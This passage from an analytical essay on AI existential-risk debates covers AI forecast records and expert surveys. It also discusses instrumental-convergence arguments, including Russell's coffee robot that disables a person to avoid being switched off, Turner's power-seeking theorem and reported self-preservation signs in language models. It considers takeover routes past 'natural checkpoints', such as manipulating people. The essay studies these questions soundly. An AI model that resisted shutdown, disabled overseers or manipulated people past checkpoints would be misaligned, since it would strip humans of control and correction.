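Companies may also give up supervision that they would all prefer to keep. Imagine two companies that sell AI agents for handling insurance claims. Each must decide whether its staff will review an agent's decisions before they take effect. Together the companies can earn £10 million a year, which they share equally if both make the same choice. If only one drops review, its service becomes faster and cheaper, and it takes £8 million and leaves its rival £2 million. But a company that drops review also lets through mistakes that cost it £1 million a year and cost other people £3 million. The table gives one company's yearly profit in millions of pounds.

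| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps review | 5 | 2 |
| Company drops review | 7 | 4 |

Each company earns £2 million more by dropping human review, whatever its rival does. Both therefore drop it, even if their managers sincerely believe that agents need it. Each makes £4 million when it could have made £5 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Other people lose £6 million a year.

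Dropping review brings in £3 million of extra business whatever the rival does, so it is profitable only if mistakes cost the company less than that. If courts make each company pay for all the harm it causes, that cost rises to £4 million, and keeping review becomes the better choice by £1 million. A regulator could get the same result with a fine. If inspectors catch one offender in four, the fine has to exceed £8 million to cost offenders more than £2 million on average. No law is needed if mistakes would cost the company more than £3 million anyway, for example by driving customers away. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", expect that poorly controlled AI will often be too unreliable to make business sense.

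In the 2019 debate, Bengio favoured financial penalties for companies that damage the common good even when they break no law. Russell replied that this works for air pollution, because people can measure it and charge for it, but that nobody knows how to put a price on a system's manipulation of what people want and believe.

Liability also works worst for the largest harms. Suppose each company is worth £1 billion, and dropping review creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe that costs the world £10 trillion. The average cost to the world is £10 billion a year. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its average loss from the catastrophe is only £1 million a year. With the £1 million for ordinary mistakes, its total loss is £2 million, still less than the £3 million it gains by dropping review. A rule that requires review in advance avoids this weakness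 because it doesn't depend on whether the company could pay afterwards.

Even without a law, competition does not have to end this way. Two companies that compete every year can each keep review as long as the other does, and drop it for good if the other drops it. A company that drops review first then earns £7 million that year and £4 million a year afterwards, compared with £5 million a year if both keep it. The arrangement holds if each company values a pound of next year's profit at two-thirds of a pound or more today, which most would. But each must be able to see whether the other has kept review, and this becomes harder as more companies enter the market.

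It is also hard because review can decline without officially ending. A company might check every decision at first, then a sample, then only the cases that the agent marks as doubtful, and finally read the records now and then. Nobody decides at any particular moment to make the agent autonomous. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful computer, "Don't build one", would be easier to follow if there were such a moment. This gradual decline in review produces operational autonomy, but a claims agent that works unsupervised still has no aims except handling claims.

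### Tools as an alternative

People would have less reason to give up supervision if they could get what they want from tool AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can, but he still does the driving.

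*Tools versus agents* quotes his definition of a tool as a system that recommends an action and also reports the action's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would score well. Suppose people ask a system how to prevent human suffering, and it finds two plans. One is to kill everybody, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A tool lists both, and people can choose the second.

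That choice is easy because anyone can see that killing everybody is wrong. But a plan for running a national power grid might contain thousands of steps, and its readers might not know which were dangerous. The protection a tool offers then depends on how well it explains its plans. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists further problems with systems that only answer questions. Their answers might manipulate users into asking easier questions, or lead people to simplify or control the world, which would make it easier to predict. People with bad intentions can also use a perfectly safe tool.

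Gwern's main argument is that agents will outperform tools and so replace them. Having a person approve each action slows a system down, which in a business such as high-speed trading means losing to competitors. He also expects agents to become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to compute next will learn more than one that waits for people to choose. Speed matters less in fields such as medicine, where the pace depends on trials and patients, so his argument does not show that agents will replace tools everywhere. But it does give companies a reason to want agents even if no customer asks for autonomy itself.

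Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputed the assumption that very capable AI must take the form of a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described an economy of separate AI services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One translates, another designs circuits, and others develop new services. He argued that together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could do, including research on better AI, without any service needing long-term aims of its own. But customers might still want a service that manages a whole company for them, and such a service would be an agent.

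Bengio and colleagues made a more specific proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that proposes theories to explain the data and another that uses the theories to answer questions. The outputs of both parts would include estimates of uncertainty. The system would have no goals in the world. People could use it for research and as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

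These proposals partly support the autonomy rebuttal, since they suggest that people could get much of the benefit of advanced AI without making it autonomous, but they do not show that people will choose to do so. Bengio and his colleagues proposed their design because they believed that companies were already building agents, and the guardrail is needed only if such agents exist. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can ask it for the next step, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. To prevent this, everyone with access to the tool would have to refrain from writing such a program.

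### Goals that come with the task

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, acquire resources, improve itself and keep its goal from changing, unless its designers took steps to prevent this. His example was a chess-playing robot, which cannot win games once it is switched off and can play better with more computing power. Without special precautions, he warned, it would resist being turned off and would try to break into other machines and copy itself. If he is right, a machine might also replicate itself without a developer designing it to.

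In the 2019 debate, Russell reduced the argument to a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice in which each action earns known rewards and leads to new situations with known probabilities. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, say with 1 point. A person nearby might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, the robot expects 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. Its best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. Russell stressed that nobody had given the robot any hatred or survival instinct.

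LeCun replied that designers would put safeguards into the objective. This works in Russell's model if the robot loses more than 0.01 points for disabling a person, because its best policy is then to leave the button alone. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door, or fetch the coffee while the person is on the telephone, it can avoid both the penalty and being switched off. The designers then have to penalise those actions too, and any others they have not thought of. LeCun accepted that mistakes would happen and expected people to add new terms as problems appeared, but they can do that only if the machine does not stop them.

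He also pointed out that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on. This limits the argument and is a reason to prefer short tasks with a clear end. Another participant, Elliot Olds, had given the example of making as much money as possible on the stock market. The limit doesn't apply to that goal because the task is never finished.

Zador doubted that disabling people would be the best solution in any realistic setting. He argued that people would retaliate, so disabling them would be risky for any robot that was not all-powerful. An all-powerful robot would have countless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly natural. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that machines would turn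 to violence. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off, as Zador's would with its force field.

Bengio thought both sides might agree on more than they realised. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance that people could give machines the right objectives, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. Bengio was not sure that people could solve the problem, but he thought it reasonable to hope so.

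LeCun and Pinker claimed that AI will have dangerous drives only if people build them in. Russell's coffee robot is a counterexample to that general claim. Pinker was right, however, that intelligence does not come with any particular goal. Bostrom agrees, and his orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Russell illustrates this with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. By the same reasoning, a machine whose goal leaves people out will not start caring about them just because it becomes more intelligent.

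In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker also argues that a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam would not flood a town, because the ability to weigh conflicting goals is part of intelligence and engineers could not forget to install it. He thinks any system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what its makers meant. He is probably right about that, but a machine can know that people object to a flood without having any goal that makes the objection matter. Pinker has himself argued that knowing and wanting are separate.

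### How many goals favour staying on?

The coffee robot example proves that a simple goal can favour resisting a shutdown, but it doesn't show how common such goals are. Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complains that nobody in the 2019 debate saw that this was the real question. He thinks they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that a system will learn to seek power.

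A small example illustrates his own answer. A machine has four possible final outcomes. In one of them it is off, and it can reach the other three only by staying on. If its goal is picked at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be the best one, staying on is the best policy three times in four.

Counting gives the same result without probabilities. Suppose a goal gives the four outcomes 10, 6, 3 and 1 points, with the 10 going to the outcome in which the machine is off. These scores can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. The machine does best by being off in 6 of them and by staying on in the other 18, so even if a goal favours shutdown, most rearrangements of it do not.

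Alexander Turner and colleagues generalised this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined power, roughly, as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. They proved that if one action keeps open all the outcomes another does, or an equivalent set, plus others, it is at least as good as the other action under at least half of the rearrangements of any goal. Switching a machine off usually leaves it with very few options, so for most goals the best policy avoids shutdown.

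The theorem is about optimal policies in a simplified, fully known environment. Real AI systems are not optimal, and developers do not choose those systems' goals by shuffling scores. Experimenters have found some signs of self-preservation in language models, but the theorem does not show what a particular training method will produce.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were drawn at random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires from changing and prefer choices that allow more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that these results give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. Developers also try to influence what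 their systems aim at. In the four-outcome example, if training makes "off when asked" the best outcome for nine goals in ten, only one in ten favours staying on.

The example counts "off" as a single outcome, although the world could go on in many different ways after a shutdown. Allowing for several such futures need not remove the advantage of staying on. Suppose that four equally likely futures might follow a shutdown, while a machine that stays on can choose among three. If each of the seven gets a random score between 0 and 1, the best of the three beats the average of the four about 84 per cent of the time. Staying on is usually better here because only a running machine can choose, which fits Gallow's finding that random desires favour having more choices and leaving less to chance.

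Neither Turner's theorem nor Gallow's objection supports the assumption that a machine will accept being switched off unless somebody builds in a reason to resist. A machine with random goals tends to resist by default, so developers have to build in the acceptance. They may well succeed, but according to the autonomy rebuttal, machines would be safe whether or not they did.

### Checkpoints

Perhaps none of this matters if people would see the danger coming and step in, as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine. They write that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI can do none of these on its own. It needs people to mine metals, build chip factories and power stations, and lay cables. A superintelligent AI could do without people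 only if machines did all of this, and every major step towards such an economy would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Weapons of mass destruction under AI control would be another checkpoint, as would each expansion of computing, since "data centers do not build themselves".

Pinker agrees that without human cooperation an ambitious AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". According to the Korean news site inews24, LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that an AI with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity, because AI improves gradually and in many separate fields.

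This is a strong argument against an overnight takeover. Chip factories take years to build and employ thousands of people, and even a hostile superintelligence would be in trouble if it destroyed the people who kept its power stations running. The argument is weaker against a slow loss of control, because a checkpoint protects people only if somebody there has a reason to stop and the power to do so. People build data centres because they expect to profit from them. Each further step towards an automated economy would look profitable too, and a company that declined to take it would be like the insurance firm that keeps review while its rival does not. Pinker thinks a takeover is impossible unless people work to give the machine control of large parts of the engineered world, but people might do that work for ordinary wages.

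Gradual progress gives people more checkpoints, but it also makes each one less noticeable. If the economy becomes fully automated through a thousand small steps, there may be no single step that plainly increases the danger. Richards and colleagues call the checkpoints "red flags", but do not say how much automation would be too much or who would have the authority to halt it.

They recognise that an AI might get round a checkpoint by persuading people to build or deploy things for it. They propose training people and developing software to resist manipulation, as organisations already do against phishing emails. That would help against known forms of manipulation, but phishing still succeeds often enough to be profitable, and a superintelligent system would presumably be more persuasive than the criminals who send those emails.

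One of their examples also weakens their argument. To show that intelligence does not decide which species survive, they point out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species. The plants had no intentions, and the harm was a side effect of their growth, much like the harm Bostrom's paper-clip machine would do.

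The essay's most original argument is that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because people are as essential to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people. This reason would last only as long as the dependence, which the checkpoints on the way to an automated economy would end. Until then, a system would have good reason to cooperate with people whatever it would do later, so they could infer little from its good behaviour at the early checkpoints about how it would behave after the last one.

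## How past predictions and expert surveys have fared

People who make the timescale rebuttal often appeal to expert opinion. The weight that opinion deserves depends partly on how accurate experts' past predictions of AI timelines have been.

### Early errors in both directions

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, as Dafoe and Russell relate, Leo Szilard conceived the neutron-induced chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor nine years later. The missing step was an idea that nobody had yet had, and expertise is little help in predicting such ideas. Forecasts that AI is far off could be wrong for the same reason. But people retell this story because it is striking,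 and nobody collects the cases in which a famous scientist called something moonshine and was right, so the story cannot show how often such dismissals fail.

The founders of AI made the opposite mistake and expected progress too soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. I. J. Good, who gave one of the first warnings about superintelligence, thought it more probable than not that within the twentieth century someone would build the self-improving machine he described, but no one did. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that the field had not delivered what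 it promised, and they cut most of its money.

Sceptics of the period were not always right either. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was right that the founders were far too optimistic, but in 1965 he wrote scornfully about how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to one.

### A collection of dated predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that the Singularity Institute had gathered. Ninety-five of these gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year.

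The predicted dates differed by many decades. More than a third of the predictors expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were writing. That is soon enough to interest readers, but far enough away that few will remember to check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no evidence for it.

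Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, traced it to a spreadsheet error in 2016, and they agreed with her, but people still repeat the finding. Their explanation of why expertise might not help holds up better. People learn to judge well when they get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do every day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades to learn the result. The sample of predictions was also far from random, because researchers with no firm view seldom publish a date.

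### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasters now get feedback on smaller questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and most of the others were specialists in AI and other sources of catastrophic risk. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the result as a hit for those who had predicted it.

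Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3 per cent chance happen about once in 43 times, so one such surprise would prove little. But the participants had also predicted AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and there too progress was faster than they expected. Across the four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. The four results are not independent, because a model that is better at one of these tasks is usually better at the others.

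The superforecasters had also put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among the AI specialists. Across all the questions that had come due, on AI and everything else, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who had predicted the near term well were no more or less worried about extinction than those who had not. The institute's results therefore don't support the idea that the superforecasters were less worried because they underrated the technology.

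On 1 January 2018, the sceptical roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to mark them every New Year's Day until 2050. He has done well on self-driving cars, which spread much more slowly than their makers had promised. He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and gave himself credit when large language models took off in 2023, which was generous because those models are deep learning. Many of his predictions take the form "no earlier than", such as no earlier than 2048 for a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. Such a prediction can fail only if progress is surprisingly fast, and otherwise nobody can mark it for decades.

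Bold predictions of rapid progress have often missed their dates. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven it follows and counted four as failures:

- Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- the forecast by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025
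- the forecast by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, and it marks a forecast wrong whether the event comes a year late or never.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. A reader who took "in six months" from a company leader to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also rated his own forecasts for the end of 2026 as too slow. Eighteen months is also a short period, and a forecaster who did well in it might have been badly wrong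 in 1970.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent forecast, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. The title is misleading, because the team thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were later. A distribution with a long tail of late dates usually has this gap. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing.

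*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario predicted for its first year, though most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario has superintelligence developing during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75 per cent, which would bring the end of that period forward to December 2028.

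The team has also revised its forecasts several times, changing both the milestone and the date. An "automated coder" is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly one so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's central estimate |
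|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 |

The team made the April change, recorded in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), only three months after publishing the model behind the earlier date. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the model had "huge weaknesses". It relied on the length of task that AI could complete, and nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder. They now preferred to extrapolate from how much AI was speeding up programmers. The November revision followed an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures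 AI abilities, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the original scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress.

These forecasters are right to change their dates in response to evidence, and they publish both their reasons and their misses. But an estimate that moves by a year or more because of one organisation's report cannot be very firm, and METR itself would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Other people who read the same report drew weaker conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent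 and worried that some people were overreacting. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months. The dates in these forecasts have not yet arrived.

### What Pinker and Alexander expected of GPT

The public quarrel between Pinker and Alexander in autumn 2026 was partly about their records of predicting AI progress. Alexander accuses Pinker of thinking, with each new OpenAI GPT model since GPT-2 in 2019, that AI was unlikely to become much more intelligent. His clearest example is from 2022. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then another. The psychologist Gary Marcus saw such mistakes as a sign that the models lacked something. Alexander predicted that larger versions would stop making them, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not.

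The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part in the same discussion, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that GPT-3's blunders impressed Pinker and Marcus more, while its abilities impressed him and Alexander more. GPT-4 could do the trophy sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models still failed to infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander notes that three years later an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

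Alexander was right about what the models would be able to do, and Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated them. Pinker repeatedly mistook the failings of the current model for evidence about where improvement would stop. His broader argument, that intelligence is a set of separate skills rather than one quantity, does not depend on whether a model can solve an arithmetic problem about trophies. Alexander answers it with research in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on a test, whatever its subject. He accepts that progress will level off at some point, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human ability.

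In his November essay, Pinker in turn attacks the record of the people who warn of doom, remarking that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three without giving a date. The criticism is fair, because no event short of extinction would settle whether one in three was a reasonable figure, whereas events can show that Pinker was wrong about GPT-4. When he declined the debate in September, Pinker wrote that bets should be about verifiable predictions, and he lost the trophy dispute, which was about one.

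Alexander's dates are less extreme than his part in *AI 2027* suggests. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. That leaves a 25 per cent chance that AGI is about two decades away or more. Anyone who argues that AI is decades away needs to be much more confident than that in a late date.

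### Two early polls

Individual forecasters may be unusual, so surveys of researchers are also useful. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled participants at two conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied, including 29 of the most cited. The survey defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance of such a machine existing by 2040. Among the most cited researchers, the median date was 2050.

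The most cited researchers also assigned probabilities to five possible outcomes for humanity. On average, they gave 40 per cent to "on balance good" and 8 per cent to "existential catastrophe", according to *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, a World Economic Forum article by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of this group gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of at least 15 per cent.

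In 2016 Etzioni polled fellows of the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, to try to refute Bostrom. He asked 193 fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition, and 80 replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never.

Dafoe and Russell pointed out that these answers agree with those in Bostrom's survey. More than half of the most cited researchers he surveyed had put even human-level AI more than 25 years away, so most people who thought like them would have to choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Bostrom thought his respondents' dates were too early. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 per cent of experts consider superintelligence inevitable.

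Another weakness was that each fellow could tick only one box. Someone who thought there was a 35 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and a 65 per cent chance of its coming later would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would someone who thought an early arrival impossible. The poll supports the claim that most senior researchers in 2016 expected a late date, but it did not measure how sure they were, and a policy of waiting depends on that.

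### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to large numbers of researchers who publish at leading conferences. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants get a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others get one about the full automation of labour, which is reached when machines could in principle do every occupation. Both are harder tests than Bostrom's "most human professions". The table gives the year by which the combined answers imply a 50 per cent chance of each.

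| Round | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, summarises them. In eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18.

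Between 2016 and 2024, the researchers' estimate for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2042. The largest change was between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. If the researchers had always thought it was the same number of years away, as in the common joke that it is always twenty years off, their date would have moved later. For example, someone who believed in 2016 that the chance was the same every year, and learned nothing new, would have moved from 2061 to 2069 by 2024, because eight years had passed without the event. People whose estimates are sound should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier dates were too late.

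The first survey also contained predictions about particular skills, some of which can now be checked. The researchers gave AI an even chance of writing good high-school essays by 2026 and bestselling novels by 2049, and expected to wait more than forty years for theorems fit for a leading mathematics journal. ChatGPT could write the essays in 2022, and the Navier–Stokes result came about three decades early. But the researchers were too optimistic about robots, which they expected to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. They mostly underestimated progress in language and mathematics and overestimated it in at least some physical work. The slower progress in physical work gives sceptics some support, since machines cannot do every task until they can do the physical ones.

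According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 respondents gave at least a 50 per cent chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch or fine-tune a language model. AI agents were doing similar programming work well before 2028.

### How wording and arithmetic change the date

In the 2024 round, the date for every occupation was 56 years later than the date for every task. This makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the gap, since the question about occupations was whether such machines could be built. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people picture the hardest jobs, such as surgeon or AI researcher, when asked about occupations, and something easier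 when asked about tasks.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Some participants name the year by which an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and others give the chance that it happens within a fixed number of years. The second group's answers consistently imply later dates. Many participants were probably working out an answer on the spot, since researchers with settled views would give about the same answer either way.

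Combining the answers also requires choices, which Adamczewski (2024) sets out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then merges the curves into one. Suppose three researchers put the date when the chance reaches 50 per cent at 5, 25 and 125 years away, and each assumes that the chance is the same every year. Three fair summaries of their answers give different results. The average of their dates is 52 years away, the middle date is 25 years away, and averaging their probabilities for each year, as AI Impacts does, gives a 50 per cent chance after 21 years.

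A sceptic can therefore cite 2098 from these surveys and an alarmed reader 2042, both from the same researchers in the same month. The trend is more trustworthy than any single date because the questions and methods have hardly changed. Since 2022, the dates for both tasks and occupations have moved much earlier.

### Who answers

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10 per cent). It removed some people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. In the previous round, 15 per cent replied. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, made the usual objection that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened that earlier survey and would have answered differently.

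The objection is serious, particularly for the figures on risk. In 2024, 1,489 people answered the questions on extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 51 per cent of them put the chance at 10 per cent or more. That is about 760 people, or 4 per cent of everyone invited, and nobody knows what most of the others think.

Grace answers the objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using data from the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and not risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance at the extinction questions. She also looked at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They would have had no special reason to take part, yet their median estimate of the risk was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's. Researchers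 who had taken their first degree in Asia replied less often than average, and they tended to expect AI sooner and rate the risk higher, so their lower response rate shifted the overall results towards later AI and lower risk.

These checks make it unlikely that worried activists produced the result. They are worse at ruling out the opposite problem, that people who find all speculation about the future of AI silly may have deleted the survey invitation. Grace doesn't claim the forecasts are reliable. She thinks they should be treated as rough estimates, and that they are mainly useful for disproving the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

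### The newest panels

In 2025 a panel convened by the president of the AAAI published a report that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that simply scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The survey had no question about dates, and a researcher can believe that new ideas are necessary and also expect them soon. People nevertheless sometimes quote the figure as evidence that AGI is far off.

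Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results of an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Just over 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years, 66 per cent in all. Yet 52 per cent thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent of the sample must belong to both groups.

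On superintelligence, only 12.7 per cent of Cybernews's respondents chose more than 25 years, compared with 67.5 per cent of the fellows Etzioni surveyed ten years earlier. The comparison is loose because Etzioni asked senior researchers, whereas Cybernews accepted anyone who had contributed to a paper, including preprints. The 12.7 per cent is also only about thirteen people, so the true figure could be anything from about 6 to 19 per cent by chance alone, and the selection of respondents could matter more. But the difference is so large that the sample probably doesn't explain all of it, especially since the AI Impacts surveys have also shifted towards earlier dates.

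The median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, according to Portfolio. The panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10 per cent. The One Hundred Year Study on AI, which publishes a report by an international committee every five years, avoided giving a date in 2026. According to Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, the study concluded that few people five years earlier had predicted where AI would be, and that at the current pace the next five years should be just as surprising.

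Taken together, the surveys no longer support a confident claim that superintelligence is decades away, but they do not rule out that possibility. In the 2024 AI Impacts round, half the probability still lay after 2042, and the long record of forecasts that proved too early is a reason not to dismiss these later dates.

### Late dates and substantial risk

Like Russell, some other researchers expected human-level AI to arrive late and worried anyway. In 2014 Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom expected it later than most AI scientists did, yet wanted work on the risks to begin.

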